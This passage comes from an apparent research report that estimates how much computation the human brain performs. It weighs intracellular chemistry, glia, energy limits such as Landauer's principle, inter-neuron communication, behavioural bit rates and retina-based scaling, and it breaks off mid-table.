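How detailed a copy of the brain would need to be depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has it when we can predict its large-scale behaviour without following its smallest parts. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without tracking each atom, but they can't treat turbulent fluids this way because small disturbances keep affecting the large ones. If the brain has scale separation at the synapse, a simulation can replace the synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for its strength and its effect on the next cell.

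Nobody has shown where the separation lies, or even that there is one. Researchers have influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed by stimulating a single neuron, so small events can sometimes have large effects. But a neuron is far larger than a molecule. Heat constantly jostles molecules at random, and Sandberg argued in 2013 that a brain that depended on such tiny details would behave erratically. This is a good reason to reject 1e43 as a requirement, but it may still be necessary to track concentrations, which are much more stable because they average over many molecules.

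At Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop, two participants thought a first emulation might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes. They expected later emulations to run mostly at the level of spiking neurons or electrical states, once researchers understood the basics. A high estimate for the first emulation may reflect ignorance about what can be left out.

### The case for computation inside cells

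Thagard cites a 1997 proof by Marcelo Magnasco that chemical reactions can compute anything a Turing machine can, which means anything an ordinary computer can with enough time and memory. In 1995, Dennis Bray showed that proteins in a cell can act as computing elements, and that a network of them can be trained like a neural network. But neither result shows what neurons use their chemistry for.

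Upinder Bhalla, who models the chemistry of synapses, has made the case in more detail. In 1999, he and Ravi Iyengar simulated networks of signalling reactions and found feedback loops that could sustain themselves. A brief signal can leave such a loop in a new state, so the loop could act as a memory. The reactions could also combine signals over very different timescales.

According to Carlsmith, Bhalla suggested in 2014 that chemistry performs about a million "computations" per second in each neuron. For 1e11 neurons, this comes to 1e17 per second, which is far below Thagard's total and equal to the top of Carlsmith's range. It isn't clear how many FLOP one of these computations would take. If each took 100, the total would be 1e19 FLOP/s.

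The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that the brain stores memories mainly inside cells. Animals remember quantities, such as how far they have travelled from the nest, and use them in later calculations. Gallistel thinks a synaptic weight is poorly suited to storing a number, because many experiences can change the weight and the cell has no obvious way to recover the original value. A molecule such as RNA could store a number in its sequence, much as DNA stores genetic information.

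Supporters of this view often cite two experiments. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues worked with Purkinje cells in the cerebellum of ferrets. They stimulated a cell's input fibres, then sent a second signal after a fixed delay. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the time the second signal was due, even though the input contained no information about the delay. In 2018, David Glanzman's group took RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into slugs that hadn't. The recipients then held a defensive reflex for longer, as the shocked slugs did.

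The ferret experiment is the stronger of the two because it suggests that the timing mechanism is inside the cell. In the slugs, the RNA might have made neurons more excitable without carrying a specific memory.

If Gallistel is right, estimates of the brain's memory may need to change more than estimates of its FLOP/s. If every neuron retrieved a stored number ten times per second and performed 100 FLOP with it each time, the total would be 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

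Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the microprocessor study, suggested to Carlsmith that learning might tune the ion channels in a neuron's membrane as well as its synapses. Neurons have many more channels than synapses. Few neuroscientists study this possibility, partly because they have poor tools for measuring how channels change. If learning adjusted a thousand channels separately for every synapse, and compute grew in proportion, Carlsmith's range would rise from 1e13–1e17 to 1e16–1e20 FLOP/s.

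But a cell seems more likely to adjust how many channels of each type it has in each part of its membrane. A neuron may have a few dozen channel types. The rat cell that Beniaguev and colleagues simulated had 12 types in each of about 640 segments, which would make about 7,680 adjustable quantities. A human neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so this version of Kording's idea might only double the number of things the brain learns, or increase it a few times over.

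### Whether a cell's signals limit its computation

The main argument against counting molecules is that a model can ignore anything inside a cell that never changes the signals the cell sends. The same argument supports counting synaptic events. Even muscles contract only when spikes from motor neurons reach them, and those neurons fire in response to signals from other cells.

This seems right as long as "signals" includes everything by which one cell affects another. Besides spiking, cells release hormones and gases, pass current directly to their neighbours, and grow new connections. The argument also has to include future signals, because a chemical change might have no effect until a particular input arrives a month later, and an experiment that records the cell for a few seconds would miss it. The good fits to Beniaguev and colleagues' simulated cell don't cover such delayed effects,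 because the cell's properties were fixed and it couldn't learn.

Several of Carlsmith's experts thought that the step from a neuron's input to its output must be fairly simple, because a neuron receives and sends so little information. Carlsmith roughly estimates that a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and may send only about ten.

The conclusion doesn't follow, as Carlsmith shows with the example of factoring. RSA-240 is a 240-digit number, or about 800 bits, made by multiplying two large primes. When researchers set out to find the primes, the work took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core running at 2.1 billion ticks per second:

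900 years × 3.2e7 seconds per year × 2.1e9 ticks per second = 6e19 ticks

A neuron receives more than 800 bits every second, so the size of its input doesn't rule out a very hard problem. Markus Meister told Carlsmith that various human movements carry only about 10 to 40 bits per second, so inferring little computation from a small output would also imply that a whole person needs hardly any.

The signalling argument thus limits what a model has to reproduce, but not how much computation the model needs to do so. To show that the chemistry inside cells adds little computation, we need evidence about what that chemistry does.

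Neurons don't appear to be solving problems like factoring. Two of Carlsmith's experts pointed out that the earliest neurons probably did very simple jobs, and that neurons in the human brain don't look very different from those in simple animals. They expected that evolution had recombined simple parts rather than put elaborate computation inside each neuron. Erik De Schutter was less persuaded, since evolution tends to add complexity rather than remove it.

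Speed is probably better evidence. If each reaction in a chain takes a second, the chain can't get through many steps before a person has to answer a question or catch a ball. A cell can run many reactions at once, which partly makes up for their slowness, but only on problems that can be split into parallel parts. So slow chemistry seems unlikely to add several orders of magnitude to the compute needed for quick tasks. The argument is weaker for learning, which can take days.

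### Neuropeptides, glia, gap junctions and electric fields

Some signals bypass ordinary synapses. Many of them clearly matter, but they don't necessarily take much computation to model. Thagard notes, for example, that a lack of dopamine causes Parkinson's disease. Yet a simulation could represent a rise in dopamine across a whole region by changing one number.

Carlsmith asks how fast each signal is, how precisely it targets particular cells, how common it is, and how good the evidence is that the brain's tasks depend on it. The table applies these questions to four signals, using details from Carlsmith, Thagard, and Sandberg and Bostrom.

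| Signal | Speed | Spatial precision | Frequency | Evidence that tasks depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptides | Hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes | Groups of cells, up to hundreds of micrometres away | Often hundreds of spikes per packet released | Strong |
| Astrocytes, a type of glial cell | A tenth of a second to many seconds | Sometimes a single synapse | Roughly one for every three to five neurons | Growing |
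| Gap junctions | Microseconds | The two cells they join | Rare compared with chemical synapses | Good in some circuits |
| Electric fields | Almost immediate | Nearby cells | Present whenever neurons are active | Weak in most of the brain |

Neuropeptides are larger molecules than ordinary neurotransmitters, and they drift through the fluid between cells. Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig called them "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another. They estimated that a cell releases a packet of the neuropeptide oxytocin only once every few seconds. If all 1e11 neurons released a packet every three seconds, they would release about 3e10 packets per second, at most a three-hundredth of the number of synaptic events.

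A simulation would also have to compute how molecules move. If it divided the brain into about 1.4e9 cubes, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, and tracked 200 chemicals in each, with ten updates per second and ten FLOP per update, it would need about 3e13 FLOP/s. That adds very little to most estimates. But cubes a hundredth of a millimetre wide would require 1,000 times as much computation, or 3e16 FLOP/s, which is well above Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15.

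The coarse grid is probably good enough for nitric oxide, a gas that can spread 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. It may be too coarse for dopamine. In simulations, dopamine from a single release was detectable only up to 0.02 millimetres away, and half of it was gone in a tenth of a second. Slow chemical signals therefore take little compute to model if cells respond mainly to averages over a region, as most of Carlsmith's sources assume, but not if fine local differences matter for many chemicals.

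Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Newer counts find about one for every neuron, far fewer than the 10 to 50 that Thagard reported. The best evidence that glia do more than support neurons comes from astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues found that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions aren't working, and then trigger a change in behaviour.

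Astrocytes appear able to detect activity at a single synapse and respond in about 120 milliseconds, although researchers used to think they were too slow and imprecise to process much information. Their response is still slow compared with a spike, so a simulation could update each astrocyte perhaps ten times per second instead of 1,000. With 3e10 astrocytes, each divided into 100 parts, the simulation would need 3e13 updates per second, fewer than the 1e14 needed to update every neuron once per millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expect that modelling glia in detail would add much more to a simulation's memory requirements than to its FLOP/s.

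Gap junctions are channels that let electric current pass directly between two cells. They are faster than chemical synapses and just as precise, so Carlsmith's first two questions give no reason to leave them out. They add little compute only if they are very rare. Current can flow through a gap junction whenever the two cells have different voltages, so a simple simulation has to update it 1,000 times per second, not just when a spike arrives. If one in a thousand of the brain's connections were a gap junction, and each chemical synapse received one spike per second, gap junctions would need as many updates as all the chemical synapses together. A more efficient program could skip some of these updates when the voltages are changing slowly.

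Active neurons also produce electric fields, which can make nearby neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating these fields would require dividing the brain into about 1.4e12 compartments. At the 1,000 FLOP per time-step and 1e4 time-steps per second they use for cell segments, this would take 1.4e19 FLOP/s. Even at ten FLOP per time-step and 1,000 time-steps per second, it would take 1.4e16 FLOP/s. Including fields could therefore raise a low estimate considerably if the brain relied on them. The best evidence for such effects comes from a few places where nerve fibres are packed tightly together, such as the olfactory system. Elsewhere, insulation around axons and the fluid between cells weaken the fields' influence, and everyday electric fields from outside the body seem to have little effect on the nervous system.

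## Energy and communication as measures

All the estimates so far depend on a choice of which parts of the brain to count. Forecasters can avoid that choice by measuring something about the whole brain, such as the energy it uses, the communication between its cells, or the rate at which a person's behaviour carries information. None of these quantities measures computation, so converting any of them to FLOP/s requires a further assumption, which accounts for most of the uncertainty.

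### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

Some physical limits on computation are too high to help compare brains with AI. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5e50 operations per second, with a memory that would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Rolf Landauer published a much tighter limit in 1961.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat that a computer gives off when it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the disorder of the cell and its surroundings together to fall, so the surroundings have to become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. The least heat per erased bit is

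k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3e-21 joules. On its 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, the brain could therefore perform at most

20 ÷ 3e-21 = 7e21 erasures per second

Carlsmith quotes a higher limit of 1.6e22, which Anders Sandberg published in 2016. Sandberg also assumed 20 watts and body temperature, but he put the minimum energy per bit at 1.3e-21 joules. The formula gives that number with the base-10 logarithm of 2, about 0.30, instead of the natural logarithm, so the figure is probably a mistake.

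Roughly 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins, and some of the rest only moves signals around. Excluding both would lower the limit by a factor of two or three, which hardly matters here.

A fixed energy supply allows fewer bit erasures per update when updates are faster. According to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), neurons that updated every 25 milliseconds could each erase 2 billion bits per update. If they updated every 200 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), only about one neuron in 60 could erase a single bit per update. This is a serious problem for theories in which the whole brain computes at the speed of molecular motion.

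### From erased bits to FLOP

An ordinary FLOP combines two numbers into one. If each number has 8 bits, 16 bits go in and 8 come out, so the computer erases at least 8 bits unless it keeps a copy of the input. Real circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication in the most efficient of several digital designs. Another approach starts from ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The brain could use at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second.

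| Assumed minimum for one FLOP | Most FLOP/s possible on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| Erasing 1 bit | 7e21 |
| Erasing 8 bits | 9e20 |
| Using 1 molecule of ATP | 2e20 |
| Using 10 molecules of ATP | 2e19 |
| Erasing 512 bits | 1e19 |

Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP.

The brain doesn't perform FLOP, so these limits don't apply to it directly. To get a limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, we have to assume that the smallest useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to replace that step. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from Landauer's principle.

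A computation can be hard without erasing information, as factoring shows. A product of two primes and its pair of factors determine each other, so a machine that replaces one with the other loses no information. Factoring RSA-240, a 240-digit product of two primes, still took about 6e19 processor clock cycles.

Engineers who work on reversible computing try to exploit this. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and stores only the 8 has lost the inputs, but if it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5 and has erased nothing. Saving the inputs of every step would soon fill the memory, but the computer can copy out the final answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear them. In theory, this takes only moderately more time and memory and allows arbitrarily long computations with very few erasures. A brain that worked this way could perform more than 7e21 operations per second on 20 watts.

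Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted doubted that brains perform many operations for each bit they erase. Jess Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, but the person needs to know only whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Jared Kaplan expected about one erasure per operation in most computing systems, because they seldom do many complicated things with a bit before discarding it. Neurons seem to fit this pattern, since a neuron's voltage resets after each spike, which erases the record of the inputs that caused the spike. Christiano was less sure about the general argument. He thought that if evolution had found parts that could do useful reversible operations, brains might have relied on them from the start.

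The hardware is a better reason to doubt that the brain computes reversibly. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, and nobody knows how to build useful machines like that. A V100 uses about a billion times the Landauer minimum for each FLOP. Brains are warm and noisy, and their signals depend on drifting chemicals, which always increases disorder. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, saw no sign of anything similar in biology, although he thought some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain.

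Analog computation is a problem for the other assumption, that one FLOP can stand in for one step. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, points out that a digital computer needs a circuit of many transistors to add two numbers, while a neuron adds its input voltages because voltages add. Rahul Sarpeshkar made a similar comparison for multiplication, which takes about 3,000 transistors in an 8-bit digital circuit and four to eight in an analog one. If a dendrite's physics performs computations that would take many FLOP, while erasing few bits, a digital replacement could need more FLOP per second than the number of bits the brain erases per second.

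### What neurons spend, and what the limit rules out

Neurons use far more energy than the minimum needed to erase a bit. A spike in the cortex uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, each of which releases about 25 kT (k times T, the natural unit of heat energy at a given temperature). One spike therefore uses about 6e10 kT, nearly a hundred billion times that minimum.

In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues concluded that synapses and cells in the eyes of blowflies use 1e5 to 1e8 kT of energy per bit of information. The review *Brain activity and cognition* gives their result as about 5e-14 joules, "or equivalently" 10,000 ATP molecules, but at 25 kT per molecule, 5e-14 joules is closer to 500,000 molecules. Both figures still fall within the range of 1e5 to 1e8 kT. If a human brain used all of its 20 watts at these two rates, it could handle between 4e14 and 2e16 bits per second. Merkle's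 energy-based estimate of 2e15 operations per second falls within that range. The comparison is rough because energy use differs between types of neuron and the blowfly figures are for transmitting a bit, not for computing with one.

Dividing 20 watts by an estimate of the brain's operations per second gives the energy available for each operation.

| Quantity counted | Operations per second | Joules per operation | Multiple of the Landauer minimum |
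|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 1e15 | 2e-14 | 7 million |
| Top of his mechanistic range | 1e17 | 2e-16 | 70,000 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2e21 | 1e-20 | 3 |
| Electrical state of cell segments | 1e22 | 2e-21 | 0.7 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 1e25 | 2e-24 | 0.0007 |
| Switching in microtubules | 1e28 | 2e-27 | 0.0000007 |

If every operation erases a bit, the multiple cannot be below one. The limit therefore rules out the last three figures as claims about what the brain computes, unless its operations are reversible. It also rules out Thagard's total for proteins, even at the 1e23 he printed.

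The limit doesn't show that these figures are wrong as estimates of the compute needed for simulation. A computer might need 1e25 FLOP/s to track the brain's small molecules. Some high figures also fit within the brain's energy budget. At perfect efficiency, the lower microtubule estimate, 1e21, would use only 3 of the brain's 20 watts if each operation erased one bit. The limit also does little to constrain Penrose and Hameroff's theory, because quantum computers are a type of reversible computer.

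The seven-layer network is just inside the limit if each FLOP erases one bit and outside it if each erases eight. In either case, a real neuron would have to work within a factor of a few of the minimum energy to perform that many irreversible operations, which is very hard to believe when the cell uses 6e10 kT on a spike. More likely, the network needs that many FLOP to imitate the cell.

Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to require more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He relies mostly on how much energy the brain's parts waste. That argument doesn't depend on Landauer's principle, and it would support a limit below that about as well.

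### Whether the brain is close to the physical limits

In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell claimed that the brain is at the frontier of what physics allows for speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, so a machine could improve on it in one respect only by doing worse in another. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, calls these claims radical and reports on a prize contest about them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued the opposite in 2021, writing that brains have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite before it can fire again, and that this makes their computation about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

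Part of the disagreement is about which limit to use. Landauer's minimum is the energy needed to erase one bit, however slowly, and excludes the energy needed to send the result anywhere. A brain has to send signals over centimetres in a few milliseconds, reliably enough to keep the animal alive. These requirements raise the minimum, and Cannell's claim can be right only if they raise it by several orders of magnitude. Ganguli thinks brains save energy by tolerating drifting molecules and failing synapses as long as the final result is good enough for survival. That is a reason to think the brain is well suited to its power supply, but it doesn't show that nothing could do better. Some evolved processes come close to Landauer's minimum. Kempes and colleagues found in 2017 that cells assembling proteins from genetic instructions use only about ten times the minimum. Neurons are much further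 from it, and *Brain activity and cognition* attributes part of the gap to noise and redundancy.

The dispute has a limited effect on forecasts because a developer can use more power than a brain does. Ganguli says that training a large language model can take tens of megawatts, about six orders of magnitude more than a brain's 20 watts. The gap in total energy is smaller. Three months of training at 20 megawatts would take 1.6e14 joules, about 8,000 times the roughly 2e10 joules a brain uses in its first 32 years. The developer can then copy the trained model as many times as it likes.

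### Traffic between neurons

AI Impacts prefers to measure communication because it is easier to estimate than computation. Spikes carry nearly all the brain's long-distance messages, and researchers can record them, whereas nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Communication also uses a lot of the brain's energy and space, which suggests it limits what brains can do.

The matching measure for computers is traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In a benchmark called Graph 500, a computer builds a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges. It then picks a starting point and finds all of its neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on. The score is the number of edges the computer follows per second. Following edges takes very little arithmetic, so the score mostly depends on how fast the machine can fetch data from scattered places in memory and pass messages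 between processors.

On this scale, AI Impacts' count of spikes crossing synapses puts the brain at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS. The best supercomputer in 2014 scored 2.3e13 and was therefore already within the brain's range. To get from TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight leading supercomputers and found an average of about 1.7e9 TEPS for every 1e12 FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, then

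low end: 1.8e13 ÷ 1.7e9 × 1e12 = 1e16 FLOP/s

high end: 6.4e14 ÷ 1.7e9 × 1e12 = 4e17 FLOP/s

This range is higher than most of Carlsmith's mechanistic range because the method in effect counts synaptic events and assigns about 590 FLOP to each, whereas Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100. The figure of 590 is the supercomputers' ratio of FLOP per edge, so it comes entirely from supercomputer design.

Brains probably don't share this ratio. John Gustafson, then a director at Intel Labs, said that manufacturers had made high-precision arithmetic so fast that it was almost irrelevant for predicting performance. If so, the supercomputers could do more arithmetic than their communication could keep up with, and a machine that matched the brain could need less arithmetic. The ratio also changes with hardware design, since graphics processors do more arithmetic per unit of communication than traditional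 processors did. Finally, the benchmark's networks differ from the brain. Each point has about 32 connections, compared with 3,600 to 6,400 for a neuron, and the connections are random, which makes them harder to follow than the brain's, which are probably more local.

AI Impacts also leaves out communication inside neurons. A spike may carry more information than one traversal because its timing can vary, but AI Impacts expects this to make a difference of less than a factor of two.

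Christiano suggested comparing the brain with a single chip. He estimated that neurons send about 1e11 bytes per second to nearby cells and 1e9 bytes per second across the brain. A V100 moves 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3e11 to other chips, so it exceeds the brain on both measures. If we know nothing else, we might guess that it also computes at least as much as the brain, which would put the brain at 1e14 FLOP/s or less.

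But we could make the same argument using memory capacity. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 1e14 to 1e15 bytes, which would fill the memory of about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together, those chips deliver 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. Two equally reasonable comparisons with the same chip differ by a factor of at least 3,000, so neither is very useful as an estimate of the brain's computation.

It would be better to know how the brain itself divides its resources between communication and computation. AI Impacts estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert attributed about 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication.

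If their figures are right, Landauer's principle limits the cortex to about 3e19 bit erasures per second on the 0.1 watts they assign to computation. That result depends on their definition of computation, which includes only the combining of inputs inside the neuron. They count spikes and neurotransmitter release as communication. Counting each synaptic event as an operation would move part of the 3.5 watts from communication to computation. Their division does suggest that the brain is unlike a supercomputer with spare arithmetic capacity, but power alone doesn't determine the number of operations, and 0.1 watts could support a very high rate if each operation used little energy.

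### Ten bits per second

One can also measure a person's output without measuring activity inside the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements from nearly a century of research and concluded that people take in information, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

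A skilled typist shows how the calculation works. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, on average:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The figure of about 10 bits per second doesn't seem to depend on finger speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, which works out to about 12 bits per second. Memory champions take in shuffled playing cards at about 18 bits per second and strings of binary digits at about 5. Zheng and Meister's table also includes higher rates, such as 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" means within a factor of five or so.

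The senses take in far more information than a person's behaviour expresses. A cone, one of the cells that detect coloured light, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6e9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister call the ratio of roughly 1e8 between sensory input and behaviour perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour.

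Critics object mainly to what the figure leaves out. Zheng and Meister count only differences that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the case was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks but omitted the unconscious control that keeps people standing and walking. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, estimated the size of this omission. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and are recorded ten times per second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This rate overstates what the brain decides, because joints move together and a posture at one moment mostly predicts the next. Even if it were right, it would narrow the gap of eight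 orders of magnitude by less than two.

The exact output rate makes little difference to estimates of brain compute, because a low rate doesn't limit the computation in a whole person, just as it doesn't in a single neuron. A chess player with 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits by choosing one. If the choice takes 100 seconds, the rate is 0.05 bits per second, whether the player considered three moves or a computer examined a billion positions. A high rate doesn't require computation either, since a home internet cable delivers hundreds of millions of bits per second without computing anything. To estimate compute from behaviour, we would need to know how much calculation each bit takes, and that varies by task.

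Zheng and Meister ask why the brain needs so many neurons to produce so few bits, but they don't use their figure to argue that it computes little. They reject the suggestion that most of the neurons are spare copies. In the fruit fly, many types of neuron exist in just two copies, one on each side of the brain. In the primate retina, cells of the same type cover the visual field with very little overlap. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field, which shouldn't happen if other cells carried the same signals. This evidence counts against the low estimates that replace thousands of neurons with ten variables, at least for the early visual system, where most of it comes from.

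Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second is more directly relevant to memory. At that rate, a person who never slept would take in about 3e10 bits over 100 years, and the genome adds at most 6e9. The brain's 1e14 synapses could store around 5e14 bits at 5 bits each, over 10,000 times as much. A machine might therefore need much less storage than one number per synapse to hold everything a person knows, though it could still need many parameters to use that knowledge quickly. The calculation assumes that experience changes the brain only through what a person consciously perceives. To defend this assumption, Zheng and Meister cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised. They calculate that the kittens had learned only about two bits, because they only needed to register that the range of angles had narrowed from 180 degrees to about 40.

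## Measuring parts of the brain by what they do

A functional estimate takes a machine that already does what part of the brain does and scales its computation up to the whole brain. Forecasters can count the machine's arithmetic, so they don't have to convert energy or communication into FLOP/s.

In principle, a forecaster can use this method without deciding whether synapses, neurons or molecules do the computing. The forecaster still has to choose which function to match and how to measure the part's share of the brain, and each choice can change the answer by several orders of magnitude.

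### Moravec's retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Hans Moravec chose the retina because scientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs did some of the same work.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats each ganglion cell as reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one of these, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

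1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second

Moravec estimated that the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he scaled up his retina figure to get 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

This comes to 1,000 calculations per second for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at once. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he accepts that a finer-grained copy might need much more compute, but says it would be easier to design because nobody would have to discover an efficient program for each group of neurons. His 1e14 is therefore an estimate of what would be enough for someone who already had very efficient software.

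The calculation also leaves out some of what the retina does. Carlsmith notes that it adapts to light levels that vary enormously over a day, anticipates the path of a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and helps suppress vision while the eye jumps between points.

### Predicting the retina's spikes

A more demanding definition of the retina's function is based on its output, and requires a machine to take in the same images as the retina and predict when each ganglion cell will fire. Carlsmith worked out the compute for two neural networks that do this.

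Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamanders. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, where 1 would be a perfect match and the cells' own consistency limits the score to about 0.8. Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained a two-layer network on primate cells, and it captured about 80% of the variation that a model could hope to explain. Batty's network looks at a patch of 31 by 31 pixels and has 50 units in each layer, which also receive the layer's previous output:

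first layer: (961 pixels + 50 previous outputs) × 50 = 50,550 multiply-and-add steps

second layer: (50 inputs + 50 previous outputs) × 50 = 5,000 multiply-and-add steps

At two FLOP per step, each update takes about 1e5 FLOP, and the network updates every 0.83 milliseconds. The table compares both networks with Moravec's calculation.

| What the machine does | Operations per update, per ganglion cell | Updates per second | Operations per second, per ganglion cell | Whole retina |
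|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects edges and movement | 100 | 10 | 1e3 | 1e9 |
| Predicts salamander spikes | 1e5 | 100 | 1e7 | 1e13 |
| Predicts primate spikes | 1e5 | 1,200 | 1e8 | 1e14 |

The spike-predicting networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as Moravec's programs for the same tissue. Part of the gap arises because a network that predicts spikes has to update 10 to 120 times as often as a program that handles ten images per second. The remaining factor of about 1,000 comes from doing more computation at each update.

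The retina probably doesn't need all of that work. More than four-fifths of the steps in Batty's network multiply pixels by weights in the first layer, and the seven-layer imitation of a cortical neuron also used most of its arithmetic on its inputs. Carlsmith finds it surprising that the functions Moravec omitted would add four or five orders of magnitude. He also points out that a network can classify ten photographs per second with about 1e10 FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network uses, even though each photograph has far more pixels than the salamander network's 50-by-50 image.

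The figure for the salamander network also depends on how many cells share it. The network uses about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict one cell, but adding cells only enlarges the last layer, so predicting 2,500 cells takes 2.24e10. If every cell in a human retina had its own network, the total would be 2e16 FLOP/s. If 2,500 cells shared each network, it would be 1e13. Carlsmith uses the lower figure, though he says he has no clear basis for choosing that number of cells. He assumes no sharing for Batty's network, so his figure of 1e14 may be too high.

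The area of the human retina provides a check on the salamander figure. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025) gives a pixel width of 0.05 millimetres for that experiment, so the whole image covered a square 2.5 millimetres wide. Rahul Sarpeshkar puts the area of the human retina at 2,500 square millimetres. Covering that area would take 400 such squares, and 400 networks at 2.24e10 FLOP/s each would use about 9e12 FLOP/s. This supports sharing on roughly the scale that Carlsmith assumed, although human vision is sharp enough to need smaller pixels in places.

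The right definition of the function depends on what the machine is for. An artificial retina for a blind person has to produce spikes that the person's brain can use, but a machine that replaces the whole brain can pass information from its camera to the rest of the system in any form. AI forecasters are interested in the second kind of machine, so for them the spike-predicting networks probably set too high a standard, and Moravec's list of functions is too short.

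### Whether newer retina models change the figures

*Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (McIntosh et al., 2017) reported that networks of this type predict a cell's response almost as well as the cell's own variability allows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found a weaker fit when it tested a retina model on 36 cells. The correlation between the model's prediction and the cell's average response was 0.85 for the best cell, but the median was only 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. If a model fits half the cells this poorly, its compute hasn't been shown to be enough for a retina.

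Models also tend to do worse on images unlike those they were trained on. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) reports that two layers are often enough to predict retinal responses to still photographs flashed on a screen, while moving natural scenes seem to need at least three. Most of what scientists know about the retina comes from simpler stimuli, such as spots and bars. A network that could predict responses to everything an eye sees might therefore be larger than the ones in the table.

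Dobek and colleagues found evidence that the networks could also be smaller. They rebuilt the salamander network and compared it with newer designs that have about five to eight times fewer parameters. The newer designs predicted firing rates with a smaller average error but were worse at predicting when the rates would peak, so the better model depends on whether average error or peak timing matters more. Dobek and colleagues didn't report FLOP, and the reduction in FLOP could be quite different from the reduction in parameters because these networks reuse many of their weights.

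*Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) describes its models of the retina and visual cortex as lightweight by modern standards. Its mouse retina model trained in under 20 minutes, and its marmoset retina model in under 16 hours. These training times don't give the FLOP/s needed to run a retina. The newer work offers reasons to raise Carlsmith's figures and reasons to lower them, but it doesn't provide new figures to replace them.

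### Scaling up to the whole brain

To scale an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain, a forecaster has to estimate how many times more computation the brain does than the retina. Carlsmith collected several possible ratios.

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | Starting from 1e9 (edges and movement) | Starting from 1e13 (salamander spikes) | Starting from 1e14 (primate spikes) |
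|---|---|---|---|---|
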